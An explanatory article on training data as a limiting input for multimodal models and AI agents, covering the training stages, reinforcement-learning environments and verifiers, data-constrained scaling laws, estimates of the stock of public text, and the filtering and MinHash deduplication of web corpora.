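# Training data as a scarce input for multimodal models and AI agents

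## The kinds of data a model is trained on

Training data is the material from which an AI model learns. It includes text, images, recordings, worked examples, and tasks that the model attempts for a score. The model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training gradually adjusts these weights so that the model's output comes closer to the data or scores higher. Models process and produce data as tokens; one token may represent a piece of a word or a patch of an image. Developers measure data in tokens. They measure compute, the calculation required for training, in floating-point operations (FLOP) or money.

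The first large language models learned almost entirely from text that developers copied from the web. Multimodal models, which take in or produce more than one medium, also need images, audio and video matched with text. Agents click through programs, type commands or move robot arms, checking the result of each action before taking the next, so they need records of actions and their results. Much of this material does not already exist in a form developers can copy, so people often claim that good data now limits progress more than compute does. Whether that is true depends on the kind of data, because a model is trained in several stages and each stage uses a different kind.

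### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest. The model learns to predict each next token in the documents of a huge general corpus. Nobody has to label the documents, because the text itself contains the right answer. Each data item is a document, such as a web page without its menus and advertisements, a scientific article or a file of code. The Allen Institute for AI released all the data behind its Olmo 3 models, so the quantities are public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of about 9 trillion tokens from crawled web pages, academic PDFs, public code, mathematical pages and Wikipedia, from which the team took up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining.

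The typical training item for a multimodal model is an image with its caption. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026), an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes 256 tokens, and a training sequence of 4,096 tokens holds about 12.8 image–caption pairs, which leaves roughly 64 tokens for each caption. Image tokens fill about four-fifths of such a sequence but make up only about 24 per cent of all the training tokens, because 70 per cent of the mixture is plain text. Other collections keep whole web pages, with text and pictures in their original order. According to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), these interleaved documents let a model learn how several images relate to each other and to the surrounding text, which it cannot learn from isolated pairs. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) combines 75 billion tokens of these two types with 250 billion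 tokens of plain text.

Mid-training continues pretraining on smaller, selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the final stages. Developers choose the data according to the abilities they want the model to have. Olmo 3's mix of 100 billion tokens concentrates on mathematics, code and question answering, and more than half of it is synthetic, meaning that a model or a program produced it. To prepare models for work as software agents, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues at NVIDIA built their mix mainly from software projects (*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, 2026). A typical item contains a pull request (a proposed change to a project), the problem it fixes, the reviewers' discussion and the surrounding code. Such items can be tens or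 hundreds of thousands of tokens long, while pretraining usually processes 4,000 to 8,000 tokens at a time. About a tenth of the mix consists of recordings of agents at work.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples of good output. Each example pairs a request with a worked answer, which may come from a paid expert. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay by the research organisation Forethought, mentions a reported OpenAI project that paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. For an agent, the worked answer is a chain of thoughts, actions and observations that ends in a response, and *Rufus-Air* (2026) treats each complete chain as one example. Its fine-tuning mix has 9.01 million samples, which contain 66.7 million conversational turns. The model learns to reproduce 23.5 million of those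 turns and uses the rest as context.

Reinforcement learning (RL) data doesn't include a worked answer. The model attempts a task and receives a score, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that scored well. Coding tasks are the clearest example. A developer takes a version of a software repository with a known bug, adds an instruction (often the original bug report from the code-hosting site GitHub), and attaches tests that a correct repair will pass. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the agent types commands inside a sealed container, an isolated copy of the project and its software with no internet connection, and gets a reward only if the tests pass. A task can be used for training only if its tests work. *CodeMidas* (2026) runs each task six times in fresh containers and keeps it only if the unrepaired code fails both of its runs and a reference solution passes all four of the others.

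In two open model families, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, the stages after mid-training use less than one per cent as many tokens as pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) lists 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion after mid-training for Olmo 3, and 8 trillion and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as mostly bringing out and formatting abilities the model already has, which may explain the difference. But tokens are a poor measure of RL data, because the model writes the attempts itself. *What Broke & Why* used about 280 coding tasks, and the model could attempt each one any number of times.

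### An agent builds a pivot table

The task of making a pivot table in a copy of Excel can illustrate the terms used in agent training. A pivot table is a summary that a spreadsheet program computes from raw rows, such as total revenue for each region. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build RL environments, give this task as one of their examples of what an agent has to do.

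The **environment** is the setting in which the agent acts. It includes the software, such as a spreadsheet program, the files on the machine, the actions the agent can take, and the rules that determine what each action changes. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 369 desktop tasks that several later projects build on. Its environment is a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. The agent receives a screenshot, responds with a mouse or keyboard command, such as a click at the coordinates (300, 540), and receives the next screenshot. Restoring a stored snapshot before every attempt returns the machine to the same condition.

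A **task** adds an instruction, a fixed starting state and a way to score the result. *Beyond Task Completion* (Kang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) writes it as a triple (u, s₀, e) of instruction, initial state and evaluator. One task in *ToolCUA* (2026) starts from a workbook of sales records in LibreOffice Calc, a free spreadsheet program. The agent must create a new sheet with two pivot tables, one with revenue by product and one with revenue by sales channel.

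A **trajectory** is the full record of one attempt, written τ = (o₁, a₁, …, o_T, a_T), where each o is an observation and each a is an action. In one attempt, the *ToolCUA* agent, which could call ready-made functions as well as click, inspected a workbook, read the headers and data on the first sheet, and created a second sheet. It then called a function that builds a pivot table, with column F as the rows and the sum of column G as the values, starting at cell A1. A second call built another pivot table with column E as the rows, starting at cell A19. The trajectory contains all these calls and the program's replies.

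The **verifier**, which many sources call a grader, decides whether the attempt succeeded. It can be a program, a model or a person. Scale AI is a data vendor, a company that sells labelled data, expert work, tasks or environments to AI developers. Its documentation, in *Run Evaluator*, includes a verifier script for pivot tables. When the agent has finished, the script brings Excel to the front, saves the file, and compares the agent's workbook with a reference copy. It checks the pivot table's row, column and data fields, and which panes are frozen. A match scores 1 and a mismatch 0.

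Even a task this simple needs a precise instruction and a verifier that checks more than the totals. Scale AI's sample instruction asks only for a pivot table "from the unemployment data", so an agent could choose sensible fields and still score 0. An instruction in *SheetBench 50*, a set of spreadsheet tasks, avoids this by naming the customer ID as the row, the year as the column and the amount as the value. A sheet with the correct totals may still contain only typed numbers, so a check in *Verify by Doing* (2026) searches the workbook file for the parts that a real pivot table leaves there, and it found none in the case the paper documents.

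The **reward** is the number the training algorithm receives from the verifier. OSWorld allows fractional rewards for partial success. In Kang and colleagues' basic version, the reward is e(s_T), the evaluator applied to the final state, so the steps taken to reach that state don't affect the reward unless the developer adds a condition on them. Their algorithm then compares attempts at the same task. If the model tries the pivot table task eight times and the verifier accepts three attempts, the pass rate and average reward are both 3/8, or 0.375. Subtracting the average from each reward gives +0.625 for each successful attempt and −0.375 for each failed one. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely.

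Industry usage of "environment" varies more than these definitions suggest. In classical RL theory, the environment includes the reward function, as it does in the formal definition in Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) goes further and counts everything outside the model's own generation, including the handling of its memory. Barber and Denain found that some people who build and sell environments use the word for a single container with one task, while others use it for a collection of containers with many tasks. This makes sales figures and dataset sizes hard to compare. A copy of Excel may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment commonly has one, so "a thousand environments" could mean a thousand tasks or several hundred thousand.

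### Quantity, quality and coverage

Training data can be scarce in different ways, and the remedy depends on which. Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. A shortage of quantity means the developer has some data of a given kind but not enough. A shortage of quality means the data demonstrates the right skills, but poorly. A shortage of coverage means the data doesn't demonstrate the skill at all. Most of the examples below come from Forethought, but the ones about an unwritten trade and folding shirts do not.

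| Shortage | Text | Agents | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More encyclopedia articles like those already in the corpus | More coding tasks at the same level of difficulty | More recordings of an arm folding the same kind of shirt |
| Quality | Expert step-by-step solutions to difficult mathematics problems | More difficult coding tasks | Folding by a practised operator in place of a hesitant one |
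| Coverage | The working knowledge of a trade that nobody has described in writing | A record of someone building a financial model, where earlier data had only finished models | Operating machines in a factory |

These categories can overlap. Forethought classes harder coding tasks under quality, but a task that requires a skill the model has never practised could equally count as coverage. The distinction is still useful because developers can often improve quality by filtering existing data, but filtering cannot add a skill that the data lacks.

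Singhal and colleagues at NVIDIA report that pretraining corpora contain almost no interactions between agents and software, even when they hold trillions of tokens. The team mid-trained two versions of one model on 100 billion tokens each, one with agent trajectories and one without, then fine-tuned both identically. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, the version without trajectories solved 60.5 per cent of the tasks, compared with 59.7 per cent for a model with no mid-training. The version with trajectories solved 63.5 per cent. Since both versions had the same number of tokens, the three-point difference came from the content of the data rather than the amount. However, this is one early experiment on one model, and the fine-tuning included agent data, so both versions were trained on some.

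### By-products and data made on purpose

Web text was cheap because people had already written it for other reasons. They explained recipes, argued about films and published research for human readers, and developers later copied the results. Copying and cleaning the text still took work. Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team crawled academic sites and found 238 million distinct PDFs, of which 108 million survived conversion and filtering, but they did not have to commission any of the articles. Captioned images came about in much the same way.

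Software is an intermediate case. Programmers leave bug reports, changes, reviews and tests as part of the job, and Singhal and colleagues assembled 12.1 million pull requests from public repositories. These records lack most of the process, such as the commands someone tried or the recovery from a failed attempt. Office work leaves even less, because a company keeps the finished workbook but nobody publishes the clicks that produced it.

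RL needs software that responds to whatever the model does, including its mistakes, which even a perfect recording cannot do. Li and colleagues list cost, safety and privacy among the obstacles to training on live systems, and add that real settings are not reproducible. An agent that practised invoicing a hundred times in a working accounts system would also leave a hundred invoices in it. So somebody has to build a copy of the software, prepare the starting states and write the verifiers. Nine members of the OSWorld team did this by hand, and the 369 tasks needed 134 different evaluation functions. Later teams often reuse existing tasks. Of the 339 tasks in *ToolCUA*'s RL pool, 141 came straight from OSWorld, 124 were rewritten variants and 74 were new. Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task between $200 and $2,000.

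Some purpose-made data is written by language models rather than by hand. Kang and colleagues use four language models in sequence to create desktop tasks, each with an instruction, a starting state, an evaluator and a set of sample outcomes for testing the evaluator. This works because everything in a desktop task is software.

A robot trajectory pairs sensor readings with the commands sent to the motors, so collecting one requires running a robot or a simulation of one. A person folding a shirt leaves no record of joint angles or grip force, and a video shows the movement only from outside. Physical robots are also harder to run in parallel than software environments. *ToolCUA* ran about 250 software environments at once, whereas 250 simultaneous attempts at folding a real shirt would take 250 robots.

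## When data limits a model more than compute does

The binding limit on a training run is the input that would lower the model's error most if it were increased by a given proportion. If doubling the data would lower the error more than doubling the number of parameters (weights), data is the binding limit. A developer with no more data can still use more compute to train a larger model or train for longer, but with diminishing returns.

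Researchers measure these effects with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many small training runs and use to predict the loss of larger ones. The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token in text it has not trained on.

### The Chinchilla law

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), researchers at DeepMind trained models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted the results to this formula:

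L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can fully predict the next word. A/N^a is the extra loss from a model too small to represent every pattern in the language. B/D^b is the extra loss from training on too little text.

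*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a re-examination of the fit, gives the original constants as E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the parameter term is 0.36, the data term is 0.48 and the total loss is 2.53. Doubling the parameters would lower the loss by 0.075, and doubling the data would lower it by 0.086. These gains are similar, so neither input is much scarcer than the other, as expected when compute is divided well between them.

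Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so for any compute budget, one combination of N and D gives the lowest loss. The DeepMind team found that the two should grow in roughly equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. It estimated that a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens and one with 10 trillion needs 216.2 trillion. To test the rule, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, an older model with 280 billion parameters that was trained on far less data. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly, compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

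The 20-to-1 rule has held up. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found inconsistencies of up to 15.2 per cent in the model sizes, but correcting them barely changed the rule. The individual constants are less certain. In the 2024 refit, B was 2,085, with an uncertainty of 1,293, compared with 410.7 in the original.

The law treats every training token as new, which assumes that a developer with more compute can always find more text to train on.

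### What a repeated token is worth

A developer who runs out of new data can train on the same corpus again. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters, to measure how much the extra passes help. They replaced D, the number of training tokens, with a smaller number, the effective data, in which each repetition counts for less than the one before. However many passes the model makes, repetition adds at most R* times the original corpus, and they estimated R* at about 15. The first few passes are almost as useful as new data. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times had a final loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained on 178 billion tokens once.

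Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, published a more general formula in July 2026, the compute-data law:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D is still the number of fresh tokens. D′ is the number of derived tokens, which the developer makes by repeating or paraphrasing the fresh ones. The effectiveness η is how much a derived token helps compared with a fresh one, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (just as much). With no derived tokens, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law.

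The effectiveness falls as repetition goes on. If r = D′/D is the number of extra passes, then

η = (R*/r) × (1 − e^(−r/R*))

As r grows, the product ηr approaches the saturation ceiling R*, the most that repetition can add, as a multiple of the corpus. Muennighoff and colleagues treated R* as a constant. Qin and colleagues let it vary with the tokens per parameter (D/N) and the model's size (N), using R* = K × (D/N)^ρ × N^σ. They found that holding it constant made predictions of the loss about 40 per cent less accurate.

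To fit the law, they trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on up to 30 billion fresh tokens from Dolma-3, the corpus behind Olmo 3, and up to 120 billion derived ones. For repetition, the fitted constants are ln K = 10.93, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. A model with 600 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter has a corpus of 12 billion tokens, which gives

ln R* = 10.93 − 0.42 × ln 20 − 0.41 × ln(600,000,000) = 10.93 − 1.26 − 8.29 = 1.38

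R* is then e^1.38, or about 4.0, so endless repetition could add the equivalent of at most 48 billion fresh tokens. For 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the last term becomes 9.29 and R* falls to about 1.5. The table shows how much four passes over a corpus are worth in each case, on a scale where four fresh corpora would count as 4.

| Estimate | Ceiling R* | Average worth of a repeated token | Effective data, in corpora |
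|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, all sizes | 15 | 0.91 | 3.7 |
| Qin and colleagues, 600 million parameters | 4.0 | 0.70 | 3.1 |
| Qin and colleagues, 7 billion parameters | 1.5 | 0.42 | 2.3 |

The last row extrapolates to a model nearly 12 times larger than any that Qin and colleagues trained, and it may be too pessimistic. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on four passes through its corpus, their law predicts a loss about 2 per cent higher than with fresh data, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues measured a loss 0.5 per cent higher. The two teams used different corpora, so this isn't a clean test, but it is the closest thing to a measurement at that size.

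Because ρ and σ are almost equal, the model's size nearly cancels out of the formula, and R* depends almost entirely on the size of the corpus. The ceiling falls from 4.0 to 1.5 because the larger model comes with a larger corpus. If that is right, repetition helps most where text is scarce, such as in a small language or a specialised field, and least at the scale of the whole web. But the 95 per cent interval for ρ is wide, from −0.71 to −0.15.

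Qin and colleagues distinguish three regimes in training a model of a given size. Training is compute-bound while further passes over the same corpus still lower the loss. It becomes data-bound when further passes stop helping and only fresh data lowers the loss. It is model-bound when even fresh data doesn't help, because the model is too small to learn more.

A developer who is "data-bound" in this sense can still spend compute on a larger model, so data isn't always the binding limit. For the model with 7 billion parameters, once repeating its 140 billion tokens brings no further gain, the fitted law predicts that doubling the corpus would lower loss by 0.033, while doubling the parameters would lower it by 0.060. Doubling the corpus becomes the more effective choice only above about 60 billion parameters, or roughly two tokens per parameter. That is a hundred times beyond the models in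 the experiment, so the exact figure is unreliable, but a developer short of text clearly has options besides repeating it.

### Getting more from a fixed corpus

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, set no limit on compute and asked how low the loss could go with 200 million training tokens. With the usual methods, extra passes over the data or extra parameters eventually made the loss rise. The models overfitted, meaning they memorised the training text and became worse at predicting new text.

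The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each training step, which discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. The loss then fell steadily as the models grew, towards an estimated floor of 3.43, compared with 3.75 for the best model trained in the usual way. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the estimated floor to 3.17. The usual methods would need 5.17 times as much data to match that floor, which is an estimate for infinitely many models of infinite size. The team also trained five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and their averaged predictions matched what the usual methods would achieve with 3.75 times as much data.

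The same approach worked on a mathematical corpus. Kim and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model on only 4 billion of the corpus's 73 billion tokens, making eight versions and averaging them. Together, the eight versions scored an average of 40.6 per cent on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the full corpus.

Researchers disagree about how to divide limited compute between passes and parameters. Muennighoff and colleagues advised smaller models and more passes. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, advise larger models and fewer passes. They add an overfitting penalty to the Chinchilla law. In its simplest form, the penalty grows with the number of extra passes and with the ratio of parameters to unique tokens. For 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP,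 the older formula gives 950 million parameters and seven passes, while theirs gives 2.2 billion parameters and three passes. When they trained both models, theirs reached a perplexity (another measure of prediction error) of 17.7 and the other reached 19.3.

On this evidence I would side with the newer advice, partly because Kim and colleagues point out that the 2023 team excluded most of its overfitted runs from the fit. Lovelace and colleagues also found that strong weight decay reduced the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent.

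Once weight decay is strong, additional techniques help less. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on two versions of each text, one intact and one with random tokens hidden. For models with 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique data.

All these savings come from small experiments. None of the three teams pretrained on more than 6 billion unique tokens, about a thousandth of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion. The curves fitted by Kim and colleagues suggest that the fivefold saving would persist with more data, but the team expects the curves to be noisy.

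### How much public text there is

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data*, from June 2024, estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It forecast, with 80 per cent confidence, that developers would exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032.

The date when text runs out depends on how much of it developers use per parameter. At about 20 tokens per parameter, the stock of text is enough for a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which Epoch AI expected in 2028. Many developers train smaller models on far more text per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. At five times the 20-token ratio, the text would last until 2027, and at a hundred times, only until 2025.

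In 2022 the same group forecast that high-quality text would run out by 2024, which proved too early. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could match books and scientific papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five, and that models could train on the same text more than once, which multiplied it by another two to five. The estimate of 300 trillion tokens therefore already includes repetition. If the number of useful repetitions does fall as corpora grow, the estimate allows too much for repetition.

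Later writers still use the 2024 estimate of 300 trillion tokens, and reported training corpora remain well below it. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports 15.5 trillion pretraining tokens for a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* gives 32 trillion and 33 trillion for the two versions of DeepSeek V4, released in 2026 by another Chinese company, or about a ninth of the estimated stock. Datasets for language models have been growing 3.7-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Dataset size trend*. At that rate, a corpus of 33 trillion tokens would reach 300 trillion in about 20 months. A fivefold saving in data would add roughly 15 months.

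Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If developers kept to 20 tokens per parameter, their need for text would grow by a factor of about 2.2 a year (the square root of five), but Kim and colleagues estimate that web text grows by only 3 per cent a year.

Some developers still leave fresh text unused. The first phase of the data mix in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) has about 23 trillion tokens, counting repeats. The team repeated the best web pages several times and left out the large pools of medium-quality pages entirely. It evidently preferred repeating good text to adding new mediocre text, so it was short of high-quality text rather than text in general.

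Compute has also been a limit. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes a pause in the growth of pretraining partly to a shortage of GPUs, the chips that do the calculation, and partly to more efficient ways of turning compute into performance. It quotes an estimate that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs. The 300 trillion token figure therefore shows that data will probably become the binding limit on text pretraining within a few years if runs keep growing and methods stay the same, but not that it is the binding limit today.

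The stock of text also leaves out much of what multimodal models and agents need. Epoch AI excluded images and video from its forecast because it considered them easier to generate. It separately estimated how much image and video data exists, counting each image or second of video as roughly 30 tokens of text. Some models turn one small image into 256 tokens, so the choice of conversion rate alone can change such an estimate eightfold.

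A related weakness of scaling laws is that D counts tokens regardless of their content. Will DePue, in *A Stargate for Data*, observes that AI systems tend to do badly where web coverage is thin and the data is private, expensive or non-existent. Poor coverage can therefore limit an agent even when there is still plenty of text to train on.

### How much less data people need

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that recent progress has come mainly from data. Models learn little from each example (they have low sample efficiency), and developers have compensated with more and better examples instead of fixing the problem.

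In Patel's comparison of models with people, someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, though for DeepSeek V4's 33 trillion tokens the ratio is 165,000. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel reckons that self-driving cars have needed at least a thousand times more data, even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as training.

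One objection is that evolution has already done our pretraining. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so evolution can't have stored the equivalent of a trained model in it. Evolution may instead have found good rules for learning. I find this convincing, but if people owe their advantage to better learning rules, the data shortage is partly a shortage of good algorithms, and better ones could relieve it.

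Another objection is that people also see, hear and touch. Patel estimates that counting this sensory input raises the total for a childhood to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, which would cut the ratio for DeepSeek V4 to between a few hundred and a few thousand. He answers that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent with much less of this input. This argument is reasonably strong for language and reasoning but weaker for physical skills, since a blind person still has years of practice at moving and handling things.

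A third objection is that larger models learn more from each token, so a model the size of a brain might close the gap. Patel uses the Chinchilla law to show that it would not. When compute is divided in the best way, the parameter term equals b/a times the data term, or 0.84 times with the original constants. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so its data term can be 1.84 times larger at the same total loss. The data it needs therefore falls by a factor of

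(1 + b/a)^(1/b) = 1.84^(1/0.2849) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to 10. The constants Qin and colleagues fitted to single-pass runs also give 8.5, although a and b are quite different.

The formula itself is open to doubt. In the Chinchilla law, extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Xu and colleagues found that it helps large models more when the corpus is limited, and a formula that links model size and data predicted their held-out runs with about a fifth of the error. *Skaling* (2026) found that a linked formula also did better in most tests on ordinary training runs. The factor of 8.5 is therefore only a rough guide. Even multiplying it by Kim and colleagues' 5.17, which probably counts some of the gain twice, gives only about 44, and nothing in these experiments comes near 165,000.

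Patel doesn't think this inefficiency makes AI uneconomic. A company trains a model once and then uses it in billions of sessions, so even very wasteful training on each common task can be worthwhile. The difficulty is with work that nobody can anticipate and prepare examples for.

Patel infers that data drives progress partly from how quickly other developers catch up with the leaders. As evidence, Patel cites an Epoch AI figure that put the best open models only about four months behind the best closed ones. Developers can collect a leading model's answers through its public service and train on them, which is called distillation, but they can't collect the leader's training tricks that way. Patel argues that catching up would take longer if those tricks mattered most.

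Training on a leader's answers also passes on the benefit of its techniques and compute. Kim and colleagues demonstrated this incidentally. They averaged eight models trained on the same 200 million tokens, generated text from the group, and trained one small model on that text and the original corpus. The small model kept 83 per cent of the group's improvement. The generated text served as data for the small model, but the improvement came from extra compute, with no new information from the world. Fast copying therefore doesn't show whether the leader got ahead through data, techniques or compute.

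Followers also improve in other ways. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, up from 1 trillion in K2. SemiAnalysis cites Moonshot's figure of a roughly 2.5-fold gain in scaling efficiency over K2, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* describes changes to the architecture, one of which Moonshot had tried in an experimental model in 2025. Techniques like these spread because companies publish them. The Decoder found nothing in DeepSeek's report to confirm the suspicion that the company copies from GPT or Claude through distillation, though a company that did so would be unlikely to disclose it. The lag also varies by subject. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

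Reinforcement learning makes the question harder to settle because, as Patel points out, it uses compute to produce data. But the model must start with some chance of success, and for that it needs human examples. Patel's best evidence is how much of this material developers buy. They pay hundreds of experts for each skill, even for turning old documents into tidy Word files, and they would have little reason to do so if more compute could replace them.

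## Cleaning web text and keeping it current

Developers throw away most of the web text they collect. The leading open corpora all start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that regularly copies a large part of the public web and publishes each copy as a snapshot. The snapshots are full of spam, menus, broken text and duplicate pages, so the supply of usable text depends on how developers clean them.

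### From a crawled page to a training document

A crawler saves a web page's HTML, the code from which a browser draws the page. An extraction program then strips out the menus, advertisements and formatting, leaving, for example, a recipe's title, ingredients and method. Technical pages are harder to extract. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the AI developer Reflection, open-source extractors often corrupt or drop equations and code, so the team wrote its own extractor. PDFs need a model that reads an image of each page, and this model may repeat a line endlessly when a page is blank or unclear. Reflection's detector for such loops caught 99.3 per cent of the severe cases in a test sample.

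The next step is to filter pages with simple rules. For Olmo 3's corpus, Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues dropped pages whose addresses were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites. They also dropped pages that were too short or too long, had too many symbols or too few letters, were repetitive, or contained common spam phrases. They then used a small language classifier to keep only English pages.

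The table follows the web pages in Dolma 3 from 104 snapshots to the final training mix.

| Step | Documents left | Share removed in this step |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pages | 252.6 billion | – |
| Rules and language detection | 38.8 billion | 84.6% |
| Exact duplicates | 12.8 billion | 67% |
| Near-duplicates | 9.8 billion | 23% |
| Repeated passages within and across pages | 9.7 billion | 14% of the text |
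| Quality selection and mixing | At most 3.15 billion | At least 67% |

About one page in 80 reaches the final mix. Reflection's pipeline also discards most of its input. It began with 245 billion pages, of which 97 billion were distinct. The English and technical pages among them held 111 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut these by 53 per cent, filtering rules cut the remainder by 63 per cent, and quality classifiers halved what was left, to 9.7 trillion. The percentages for the two corpora aren't directly comparable, because the teams ran the steps in a different order and each step can remove only what the earlier ones left.

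Filtering rules written for ordinary prose can discard most technical text. Reflection sorted its pages into mathematics, code, science, other English text and other languages before filtering, and wrote separate rules for each group. The team found that a widely used set of general rules would have removed 80 to 88 per cent of the tokens in its finished technical collections, about 1.8 trillion in total. A rule against pages with too many symbols, for example, would remove many pages of equations and code.

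### How MinHash finds near-duplicates

Exact duplicates are easy to find because a program can compute a short fingerprint of each text, called a hash, and identical texts have identical hashes. These duplicates are very common because crawlers return to the same sites. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a collection of German academic web pages from many crawls, 86 per cent of the extracted documents were exact copies of others.

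But changing one word changes the fingerprint, so this method misses a news agency story that two papers print under different headlines. To catch such pairs, developers break each page into short overlapping sequences of words. The similarity s of two pages is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. If two pages have 700 sequences each and share 600, there are 800 distinct sequences and s = 600/800 = 0.75.

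Comparing every pair of pages directly is impractical, because the 12.8 billion pages left in Dolma 3 after exact deduplication form about 8 × 10^19 pairs. MinHash avoids most of these comparisons in four steps.

1. A hash function gives every sequence a number that is effectively random, and the program keeps only the lowest number on each page. Any of the distinct sequences in the two pages is equally likely to have the lowest number. The two pages' lowest numbers match when that sequence is one they share, which happens with probability s.
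2. The program repeats this with many different hash functions and sorts the results into b bands of r numbers each. All r numbers in a band match with probability s^r.
3. A band therefore fails to match with probability 1 − s^r, and all b bands fail with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
4. The program treats two pages as possible duplicates if at least one band matches, so the probability of catching them is

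P = 1 − (1 − s^r)^b

FineWeb, another open web corpus, uses r = 8 and b = 14. For pages with similarity 0.75, s^r is 0.100 and P is 1 − 0.900^14, or about 77 per cent. For pages with similarity 0.5, P is about 5 per cent, and for 0.9 it is above 99.9 per cent. Only pairs of pages that fall into the same group in at least one band need comparing, and these are a tiny fraction of all pairs.

A larger r makes the test stricter. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) used 14 bands of 9 numbers with a target similarity of 0.7. The formula gives a 44 per cent probability of flagging a pair of pages at that similarity and 87 per cent at 0.8, so the probability rises gradually around the target, with no sharp cut-off. Some teams therefore check the candidates again. Ettinger and colleagues computed the actual similarity of the pages in each group, while Reflection counted the word-level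 edits needed to turn one page into the other.

Combining corpora reintroduces duplicates. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) pooled Dolma 3's web pages with other sources, including FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, which are also selections from Common Crawl. Deduplication removed 11.6 per cent of the pooled tokens, mostly because these selections overlapped. Adding up the published sizes of open corpora therefore overestimates how much distinct text they contain.

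### Choosing the good pages

Rules can detect broken pages but not dull ones, so developers also train a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. Ettinger and colleagues used collections of instructions, explanations and chatbot conversations as good examples and ordinary web pages as bad ones. "Quality" here largely means resemblance to a helpful answer, so our recipe may score well if its method is clear and badly if it opens with a long family anecdote.

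Reflection instead had a large language model label several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, and trained a small classifier on the labels. The classifier scored 0.91 on a hand-picked set of difficult cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. DCLM's classifier scored 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's 0.52. The comparison favours Reflection, which made both the test and its own classifier. A better test is to train models on the pages each classifier ranks highest. With DCLM's ranking, a model would have needed on average 1.35 times as much compute as with Reflection's to reach the same loss on Reflection's general web text.

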